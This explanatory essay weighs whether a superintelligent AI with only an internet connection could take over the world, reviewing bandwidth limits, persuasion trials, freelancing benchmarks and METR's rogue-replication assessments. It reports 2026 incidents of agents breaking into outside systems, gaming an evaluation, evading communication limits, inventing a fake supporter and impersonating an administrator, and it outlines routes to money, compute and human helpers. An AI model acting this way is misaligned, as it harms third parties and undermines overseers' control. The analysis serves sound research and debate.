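# Could an AI take over the world through an ordinary internet connection, and how could people who disagree about this settle it?

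## The claim and the people who dispute it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over what happens in the world, against the will of humanity. None has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one could and how much an AI would need to start with. They disagree most sharply about an AI that has no robots, factories or weapons, only an ordinary internet connection. Some people find it obvious that a sufficiently capable AI could take over the world from there, because people already direct so much of the world's activity over networks. Others can imagine a computer sending a great many messages, but they can't see how the messages would give it control of the planet.

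The psychologist Steven Pinker has trouble taking even a more generous version of the claim seriously. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the ending of "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project in which a superhuman AI exterminates humanity in 2030. He titles that section "Really? Really?" The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who coauthored the forecast, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

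In that story, though, people trust the AI and benefit from its cures for most diseases well before it turns on them. An AI with only an internet connection would start with far fewer advantages.

### Yudkowsky's wording

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons for expecting such AI to kill everyone. In the second item, he wrote that an AI with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" would need only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" on the world. From there, he argued, it could easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities" that don't rely on anything humans run. To bootstrap here means to build up from small beginnings with whatever is at hand. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection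 can carry per second, and there is no agreed number for "medium". The phrase most naturally means a two-way network connection of ordinary capacity, with no machinery on the other end that the AI already controls.

His sentence describes what would follow if a system had enough cognitive power. It is not about any model that anyone has built, so a list of things that today's models get wrong doesn't refute it.

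If "sufficiently" means only "enough to do what the rest of the sentence describes", the claim is true by definition. It becomes a substantive claim once someone defines the level of ability independently. The usual choice is superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experts mean an AI that surpasses the brightest individuals, while others mean one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a later statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, goes further and requires superiority in "economic, scientific, and military" capacities. Read literally, that last definition assumes much of the conclusion, since an AI that surpasses humans in military capacity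 could, almost by definition, win a fight against them. The definition in terms of cognitive work leaves open whether being very good at thinking is enough.

Yudkowsky's claim also covers channels other than the internet. Anything through which a system can affect the world and learn what happened might qualify, including a typed conversation with one person. His example did use the internet, with an AI that starts online and ends up controlling microscopic machines. The claim about an ordinary internet connection is therefore a special case of his. If a superintelligence could not take over through such a connection, his general claim would be false too, provided that the connection counts as medium-bandwidth. The general claim might still be false even if a takeover through the internet were possible, because another channel might carry just as much data but reach far fewer people and machines.

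He also wrote that it would not be difficult for the system, so anyone who thinks a superintelligence might manage it after decades, with a lot of luck, disagrees with him too.

### What counts as a takeover

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He also helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he went on to define a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" in the way that humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them, Donald Trump included, would have about as much success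 as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano said the three-year risk is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Days later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, he called the danger over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

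These are forecasts, while Yudkowsky's sentence is a conditional claim. Christiano's figures depend on whether anybody builds such an AI soon, what it would pursue, and whether governments step in, and they don't assume that the AI has only a network link. A reader who thinks superintelligence is a long way off could accept Yudkowsky's claim and still find Christiano far too gloomy. A reader could also share Christiano's alarm while doubting that a network link alone would be enough, if they expect people to give AI systems robots and weapons anyway.

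Extinction is a separate question from takeover. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, but he thinks even a takeover that everyone survived would end human self-determination. Many published estimates, including Alexander's, are of the chance of extinction. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. These estimates are not directly comparable with Christiano's because they concern different events over different periods.

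Nor is a takeover the same as a slow loss of influence. Amadori and colleagues describe a range of ways in which humanity might lose control. At one end, a single AI behaves cooperatively for a while and then suddenly seizes power. At the other, people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in the economy, in politics and in social life. The gradual version might leave people just as powerless, but if they agree to each stage, it isn't a takeover in the sense of control gained *against* their will. It also doesn't depend on what an AI could do with a network connection, because people would be doing the handing over. (The boundary is blurry. People might agree to every stage and then find that they can't reverse the result.)

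Franzen, who is sceptical and worries more about humans using AI to oppress other humans, also reports a related warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. That would be a calamity, but it would be control of computers and networks, and people disagree about whether control of the world would follow.

### Three steps, and where the objections land

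Suppose that a superintelligence exists, that it has a medium-bandwidth link, and that it is aiming at a takeover. The argument then runs like this:

1. Through the link, the AI can gain resources and helpers.
2. It can turn these into physical power that does not depend on people.
3. It can prevail over resistance, both from people and from any other AIs that people use against it.
4. Therefore, such an AI could take over the world.

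Whether an AI would want to do any of this is a separate question from whether it could. For that reason, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a numbered version of the case for expecting AI to cause human extinction, has separate premises for motive and ability.

Step 2 sets a higher standard than any human ruler in history has met, since all of them depended on other people's work. It's on the list partly because Yudkowsky's wording includes it, and partly because an AI's control is weak as long as people run the power stations and can in principle stop running them.

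Yudkowsky accepts all three steps and thinks a superintelligence would find them easy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thinks enough AIs working at once could carry out the steps even if they were no smarter than people. Christiano believes superintelligence might come soon and humans would have very little chance of controlling it.

On the other side, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs AMI Labs, regards an AI takeover as science fiction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen believes that AI is a tool under human control and that fear of it resembles superstition. The two dispute different parts of the argument, and LeCun disputes more than one.

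Much of the scepticism concerns the opening supposition. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". He was responding in part to the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. As Jordan tells it, Hinton thinks that we have worked out how the brain learns, can copy it in silicon, and can pool what all the copies learn until superintelligence results. Jordan finds none of those steps credible. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that LeCun said in Seoul in October that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, lacks an adequate understanding of the physical world, and mostly reproduces what people already know outside mathematics and software. Christiano, by contrast, gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down,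 and argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for humans to compete with.

The exceptions LeCun makes are now large. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. As of December 2026, agents can write software, do research mathematics and break into other people's computer systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems, all within about a month, helped to change Christiano's mind. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that in a British government safety test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude met resistance from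 a human and invented a second user to take its side. These acts fall far short of taking over the world, but it's no longer obvious that a takeover would require wholly different skills.

Someone who believes superintelligence will never exist can still agree that it would be dangerous if it did.

Objections about ownership and security apply to step 1. Andreessen (2023) wrote that people own and control AI, as they do any other technology. If that control holds, an AI gets only the money and helpers its owners allow. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he has "zero concerns" about the recent break-ins because the agents were doing what people had asked and the sandboxes (sealed-off environments for testing) were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented all of these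 incidents. But that is an argument for keeping a dangerous AI off the internet, and the claim is about an AI that is already connected. Andreessen's argument is also incomplete, because owning a system doesn't guarantee being able to stop it.

Both men also make arguments about motive, which are easy to mistake for arguments about ability. The idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is "a profound category error", in the words of Andreessen's that AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes, because evolution hasn't primed AI the way it has primed living things. LeCun, as ThePrint quotes him, says machines will want domination only if "we hardwire it into them". Suppose that both are right. It would be very good news, and steps 1 to 3 would be exactly as strong or as weak as before. (Andreessen has a further complaint, that nobody can test the claim.)

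The common objection to step 2 is that software can't do physical work. People mine the metals, make the chips and keep the electricity running, so an AI that got rid of them would lose what it needs to run. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* partly answers this by arguing that if humans do physical work for an AI, then "the humans are the actuators from the AI's perspective". An AI can get things done through people without a body, just as an executive can by telephone, but it then still depends on those people. Step 2 is the only one of the three steps that requires something no organisation has ever had, which is the ability to operate without people.

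Against step 3, sceptics say that people would notice and fight back, with armies and with AIs of their own. LeCun's view that progress comes gradually, in many fields at once, supports this, because if no AI suddenly pulls far ahead, people will have time to notice and the defenders' systems won't be far behind. Christiano expects a more confused contest. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) covers a lecture in which he said that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against one another. If the government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from an AI or from officials and companies abusing one. People might then have plenty of force available but disagree about whom to use it against.

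## How much a medium-bandwidth connection limits an AI

The latency and reach of a connection matter here as well as its bandwidth. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, and reach is the range of people and machines on the other end. A connection can have high bandwidth and still do badly on either of these. For example, a lorry full of hard drives has very high latency, and a fast cable to a single printer has almost no reach.

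Yudkowsky's 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, puts no number on "medium", so this section uses ten megabits (ten million bits) per second in each direction as an illustration. That is much slower than a typical American home connection, which downloads at about 262 megabits per second, according to Zimmer (2024) in the *New York Times*. Zimmer puts high-definition video at about 5 megabits per second, and Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives roughly 8 for a high-quality YouTube stream, so the connection could carry one or two such videos at a time.

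### What fits through the link

Text takes up far less room than video. At 10 megabits per second, the link can carry 108 gigabytes a day each way, or 54 million pages of plain text at 2 kilobytes a page. Someone who read a page every two minutes, 12 hours a day, would need about 400 years to read them all.

Compression would fit in even more text, because English is predictable. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii had 683 people guess the next character in English texts, more than 100,000 times in all. They estimated from the guesses that each character carries about 1.4 bits of information, or 1.22 if they counted only the best guessers' trials, according to *Information Theory and Language*. Computers normally store a plain English character in eight bits, so ideal compression would fit in around six times as many pages.

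Christophe Coupé and three colleagues compared recordings of speech in 17 languages, with ten native speakers of each reading from a set of 15 short texts. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary from the French national research centre CNRS, they measured how many syllables people spoke per second and multiplied that by the average information in a syllable. A syllable carries less information when the one before it makes it easy to predict. The languages ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, but people spoke the denser ones more slowly, so all of them came out at roughly 39 bits per second. At that rate, a link of ten million bits per second can carry as much information as about 256,000 people talking at once.

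The link could carry only about 156 standard digital phone calls, not 256,000, because each call takes 64,000 bits per second to transmit the sound of the voice as well as the words. As uncompressed text, it could carry the words of about 78,000 people talking at an easy pace.

Even 39 bits per second may be too high. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that comfortable listening takes in about 13 bits per second. Their figure is lower because they assume a slower speaker and account for everything that makes English predictable, while Coupé's team accounted only for the preceding syllable. At that rate, the link carries as much information as about 750,000 people speaking.

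| Activity | Bits per second | How many would fill the link | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 | 1,000,000 | Zheng and Meister |
| Listening to English | about 13 | about 750,000 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | 222,000 to 357,000 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking | about 39 | about 256,000 | CNRS |
| Watching high-definition video | about 5 million | 2 | Zimmer |

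The argument doesn't depend on which of these figures is best, because on any of them an AI could hold far more written conversations at once than a person could, but far too few to talk to everyone alive at the same time. Sending eight billion people a minute's worth of text each would take about ten weeks. A faster connection would allow more conversations but wouldn't speed up any of them, since each is limited by how fast a person can read.

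An AI with limited bandwidth can still reach many people. It could upload ten minutes of high-definition video to a public website in about five minutes, and a million people could then watch it without using any more of the AI's bandwidth. Latency hardly matters when the AI is dealing with people, because a signal in optical fibre can travel to the far side of the Earth and back in about a fifth of a second, while people often take hours to answer a message.

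### The thinking behind the link

The connection limits what passes between the AI and the world. How much the AI thinks between messages depends instead on its chips, its electricity and how well it uses them.

Chess shows how much thought can go into a very small message. A player typically has around 30 legal moves, so it takes about five bits to send one. A good chess program beats any human by sending about five bits per move, and a faster connection would not make it play better.

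People have low-bandwidth outputs too. Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements of typing, video games, memory contests and other tasks, and found that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the 10 bits include only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, and not how hard they press it.

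Elon Musk has said that a brain implant would solve a "bandwidth problem" between people and computers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. If they're right, people are limited mostly by how fast they think, and a faster connection won't fix that. A superintelligence on a modest connection might have the opposite problem, because it could work out far more than it could send. It would then have to choose its messages well, and more thinking would help it do that.

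Sceptics can also draw on the comparison with the brain. A person with open eyes takes in about a hundred times as much raw data as this link could deliver. Zheng and Meister argue that people use almost none of it, and that a century of nonstop learning at a memory champion's pace would add up to less than 4 gigabytes. But nobody has explained why the brain needs so much input to produce so little behaviour, so it would be rash to assume that an AI could do without the data people apparently don't use.

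### Who does what the messages ask?

People who run things from a distance are evidence that a low-bandwidth connection can be enough to have large effects. A chief executive can close a factory by email, a general can move a division with a few lines of text, and a trader can trade large sums with a few keystrokes. An order of 200 characters takes 1,600 bits, so the example link could carry more than 6,000 such orders every second.

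But all three have something at the other end that already obeys them. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a version of this objection in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He asked how Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get an unwilling cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could know everything about cats and still fail. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would be in the same position because it "would have to talk to people to get what it wants", and being much cleverer than people might not help it to think like a person.

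*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, says an obvious way to get the cat into the carrier is to hire someone to do it. It also points out that people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so words can influence them without physical force.

Hawking is an odd choice of example for the sceptical side, because at one stage he could manage only a word or two a minute, a fraction of a bit per second, and he was still one of the most influential scientists alive. But he had nurses, assistants, a university and a reputation, most of which he had acquired before his communication became so slow. His life is good evidence that an established person can be influential with very little bandwidth, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer could.

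The general, the executive and the trader depend on authority to different degrees. Soldiers obey the general because of a rank that the state gave and can take back, and a stranger can't get that authority by sending well-written emails. An executive's authority comes from owners and contracts, so a newcomer can get it by founding a company, though this usually takes money and a legal identity. The trader needs the least authority, because a market will generally fill an order from any account with enough money in it, whatever other traders think of the person who placed it. The comparison therefore holds up better where money is enough to get things done than where people must accept someone's right to command.

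*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler got their way mainly by winning followers through presence, oratory and personal accomplishments, and that it's "much less clear" that an AI could inspire such loyalty by text or video. A human front man would leave the AI dependent on him, and governments can freeze its money. These are good objections, and a faster connection wouldn't remove any of them. The objection about presence may be weaker than it seems, because most of the people who obeyed Genghis Khan never met him and riders carried his orders. But he needed commanders who knew and trusted him, and an AI would need some substitute for them.

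In at least one case, somebody started without an institution. The person or group known as Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin in 2009 with emails, forum posts and a computer program, and people who didn't know who they were dealing with began running the software on their own machines. Bitcoin grew into a worldwide financial system, and everything Nakamoto sent would have fitted easily through a connection far slower than 10 megabits per second. But people joined because they liked the idea or hoped to profit from it, and Nakamoto never had the power to order them to do anything else. A stranger can get a lot of cooperation through text by offering something people want, but a takeover requires control that lasts after they stop wanting it.

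So the comparison with the general and the others still answers the objection that the connection has too little bandwidth, but it doesn't show that an AI could get anything at the other end to obey it.

### What a narrow link takes away

An AI with a 10-megabit-per-second connection couldn't download the whole internet. A single exabyte (a billion gigabytes) would take about 25,000 years to download, and people send more than that over the internet in a day. The AI also couldn't talk to everyone, and being superintelligent wouldn't exempt it from physics. Some critics on internet forums are right about these limits, but they also think the limits rule out the whole scenario.

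But the claim doesn't require the AI to read all that traffic. Most of it is video, duplicates and data that matters only to other people, and an AI with a search engine can request the pages it needs. Today's models have also learned from a great deal of public text in training, before they are connected to the internet.

A small amount of well-chosen information can rule out many possibilities. *AGI Ruin* makes this point mathematically: each bit that a system couldn't already predict can eliminate at most half of the probability it had spread over competing hypotheses. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility in a million, and 33 can single out one person among everyone alive. Real data falls far short of this limit because web pages repeat one another, people lie, and the fact that would settle a question may not be online. Some questions also need a physical experiment,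 which can't be rushed.

Feedback is where the critics have their best case. To control something that keeps changing, one has to keep finding out what state it is in. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit on this. They measured the disorder of a system by its entropy, which is the number of bits needed to specify its state, and compared a controller that acts blindly with one that looks first:

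*reduction in entropy with looking ≤ best reduction without looking + information gained by looking*

Each bit that the controller learns about the system lets it remove at most one more bit of disorder than it could without that information. Their simplest example is a switch that may be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. If both positions are equally likely, a controller that can't see the switch can't make its position any more certain, but one that learns the position (one bit) can make sure the switch ends up at 0. If the controller also had a button that set the switch to 0 from either position, it wouldn't need to know the position. In a chaotic system where uncertainty doubles at every step, the controller needs at least one new bit per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

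An AI on the example link could therefore watch only one or two machines on video, so it couldn't steer a million of them from moment to moment that way. It would have to delegate, as human organisations do. "Put the cat in the carrier" is a very short message, and the person who receives it uses their own eyes and hands to do the rest. Fine control still requires a lot of information, but that information doesn't have to cross the AI's link. The AI would, however, depend on whoever or whatever does the work at the other end.

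The limit matters more for arguments that rely on very large numbers of AIs. Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, compares disembodied AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet, attacking civilisation "just by using the Internet". He imagines a population that could compete with the world's in size. If eight billion AIs shared one 10-megabit link, each could send about one bit every 13 minutes. Either nearly all of them would have to work without using the link, leaving it to a few, or they would need many more links. Karnofsky's argument may well be right, but it is about more than a single modest connection.

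Most of this dispute would remain if the connection were much faster or slower. At a thousand times the speed, Cegłowski's objection would be as strong as before, since Hawking couldn't have talked the cat into the carrier by talking faster. A connection a thousand times slower would still carry as much as about 256 people talking at once, so Yudkowsky would have little reason to give up his claim. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* he counts as dangerous any system that can treat people as "manipulable machinery" and has *any* two-way channel to them. Speed would start to matter a great deal only at a few dozen bits per second, where the AI would be down to a single voice. Above that, the main disagreement is about whether people would do what the AI asked, and how much it could work out without seeing more of the world.

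## Gaining money, computers and human helpers online

In step 1 of the argument, the AI uses its internet connection to gain resources and helpers. Whether people would do what it asked depends partly on what it could offer them. The most important resources at this stage are money, which pays for nearly everything else, and computers, which would let the AI run more copies of itself and keep going if someone switched off its original machine.

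Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so the evidence comes from people and from today's models. If a current model can do something, a superintelligence presumably could as well. A current model's failure is weaker evidence, because a superintelligence might still succeed unless the obstacle is one that intelligence doesn't remove, such as not having a passport.

### Earning money

The best measure of whether AI can do paid work online is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 real freelance jobs gathered mostly from people who sell their services on Upwork. The jobs include architecture, game development, product design, and audio and video production. The median job took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people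 then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent tested succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Evaluators rated nearly half of the agents' submissions as poor work and more than a third as incomplete. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client wanted, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

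By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%, or around 100 projects, according to its product page. The next best model in Anthropic's table scored 21.3%, so about half of the year's improvement came with a single release.

AI can now do a good deal of the work that strangers pay for over the internet, but it's unclear whether an AI could support itself that way. Mazeika and colleagues left out every project that required talking to the client or working in a team, and they gave each agent its brief. An AI earning for itself would have to find clients, agree a price, deal with complaints and collect the money. Nobody paid the agents in the test, and when agents earn money in ordinary use, it goes to whoever is running them.

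The jobs an agent can finish may also be the cheap ones. The best agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the set's $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The $1,720 also doesn't account for the cost of running the agent. Anthropic charges $40 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Fable 5.2 writes, and $8 for every million it reads. A $200 fee would therefore buy five million tokens of writing if the AI spent nothing on reading. If it succeeded at 41.3% of $200 jobs and earned nothing from the rest, it would average about $83 per attempt, enough for about two million tokens. That might well leave a profit on many jobs, but a smaller one than the headline score suggests.

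Competition could shrink an AI's freelance earnings further. Anyone can rent Fable 5.2, so an AI of similar ability that tried to earn money by freelancing would be bidding against thousands of copies of it, all working for people who already have clients. Mazeika and colleagues propose an "autoflation" index to measure how far AI pushes down the price of the jobs in their set. An AI far ahead of everything on the market wouldn't have this problem, at least until others caught up.

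A superintelligence would be in that position if it were the only superintelligence. It could also do nearly any job in the index, almost by definition, and it could earn more by writing valuable software or inventing things than by designing logos for $200. But the law doesn't treat an AI as a person who can own property, so whatever it earned would legally belong to somebody else, who could take it.

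### Getting computers and staying on them

An AI could rent computers, which takes money and a customer account, or break into them, in which case the owner may notice and take them back. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control get money, spend it on computers and use those to run more copies of themselves. METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming very large, and they thought the authorities might be unable to shut all of it down. They relied on argument, not experiments, and were considering agents more capable than those of the time. Failing to find a decisive barrier also doesn't show that rogue replication would work, because many moderate barriers together might prevent it.

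Two years later, METR could examine real agents. In February and March 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It was assessing the potential for a *rogue deployment*, its term for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

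METR also found that agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or rebuilding a piece of software. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An AI would need all three to keep control of other people's computers.

This evidence doesn't fully apply to an AI with only a medium-bandwidth link. An agent inside an AI company starts with access to some of the best computers in the world, but the people supervising it can read its logs and shut it down. An agent out on the internet would have neither those computers nor that supervision. METR also expected its reassuring conclusion to go out of date, warning that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

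#### What happened in 2026

During 2026 it emerged that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had got into computers that they had no permission to use.

One set of cases came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The testers asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They deliberately gave it internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

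Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models entered real outside systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

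Anthropic was more forgiving at first, telling Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked that back, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Others had used an old wiki to get around restrictions on communicating with one another. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to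 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026).

As far as is publicly known, none of these was an attempt at takeover. The Claude models were trying to complete a security exercise, and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test. Public accounts of the Australian breach describe a break-in at one portal, with no sign that the agent was using it to gain lasting power. METR had looked for such signs in its assessment, before the summer's incidents. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But it knew of no agent that had taken "egregious actions to gain long-term power" outside artificial scenarios.

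Observers nonetheless describe the same events very differently. Glyn Moody complained on Techdirt that talk of agents going "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. Yudkowsky, So8res (Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026) wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay for the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name. It describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat and to "acquire resources and internet access", and borrows the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the swarms as a series of secret AI "civilizations".

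Step 1 is about ability, so it matters little whose vocabulary is better. A program that breaks into a company to cheat on a test has still broken into the company. But the evidence of ability is also limited. According to the essay itself, something wiped out each of the "civilizations" before the next began, and people had built and paid for the computers that the agents started from.

As of October, METR still thought the danger was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models as low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave. The review was fairly light and based only on the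 company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

Sceptics can fairly cite this as an expert judgement that present models couldn't do it. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's conditional claim, which supposes a system without those limits. The judgement is uncertain even for present models. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the models to game them.

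### Persuading people and paying them

In the best-known test of what a determined talker could achieve by text, a person played the AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought that humanity could keep a dangerous AI sealed in a computer with only a text channel to a human guard. They were sure that nothing it typed could persuade them to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI while one of them played the guard, whom he called the gatekeeper.

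The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours, and won by not letting the AI out. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none. The person playing the AI could type whatever he liked but couldn't offer real money or any other reward outside the game. Afterwards the two players would announce the result but keep the conversation secret.

The first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games with thousands of dollars at stake, winning one and losing two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

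Three wins in five games is surprising if you expected none, but it tells us very little about how often the trick would work. If we treat the games as independent trials, the result is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers who found the idea interesting, and the AI was imaginary. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can tell whether the gatekeepers who let the AI out met an overwhelming argument or just decided that doing so would be a useful warning to other people. The games are evidence against the claim that everybody would find it trivially easy to refuse. Yudkowsky would add that a superintelligence should be better at persuasion than he is.

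Unlike the AI in the game, an AI with an internet connection is already out of the box, and it doesn't need any particular person to give in. If it asked 10,000 people for help and one in a thousand agreed, it would have ten helpers, but the other 9,990 people would know about the request and might tell someone.

#### What the trials measured

Randomised trials are much better evidence than the games. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group that no model had tried to persuade, the most persuasive version moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed.

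The models persuaded people mainly by packing in factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, made little difference. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and telling it to use a better strategy raised it by as much as 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. If the most persuasive version's effect faded as much, its 16-point shift would shrink to about 6 points.

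Two other trials suggest that how far a model can shift people's views depends heavily on the subject. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), tested models before national elections. A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points in her favour on a 100-point scale, while similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by around 10 points. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had a model argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

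These are large effects by the standards of political persuasion, where an advertisement may barely change opinions. An AI that could move millions of people by a few points might swing a close election. But the trials measured opinions, and moving a slider on a screen takes little effort. Someone who goes from 40 to 56 on a question about taxes has not agreed to work for the AI. The people in these studies had also agreed to take part, and most had been paid. For step 1, a few people willing to do a lot for an AI would be more useful to it than many people whose opinions had shifted slightly.

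#### Why paying is easier

Hiring someone doesn't require changing what they believe or want, as persuading them does, because you can offer money, which they already want. For example, in the research behind the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 samples of past work from 358 freelancers at an average of $41 each, or around $22,500 in total. The freelancers didn't need to hold any view about AI or feel any loyalty to the buyers.

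They did, however, know roughly what they were selling and why. A hired helper has less reason to go along with something frightening or illegal, and will normally stop when the payments stop. This limits what an AI could openly buy, although many of the tasks it might need would look ordinary to the people doing them, such as delivering a parcel without being told what it is for.

Deception is a third possibility, and agents have already tried it. Field's report on Anthropic's models describes an agent in the British test that invented another person to back it up when it met resistance. Techdirt reports that the OpenAI agents on the wiki impersonated one of its administrators. These cases are evidence that current models will sometimes deceive strangers to get a task done. They are weak evidence about how often strangers believe the deception, and no evidence that anyone would keep helping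 after discovering it.

### Can it keep what it gains?

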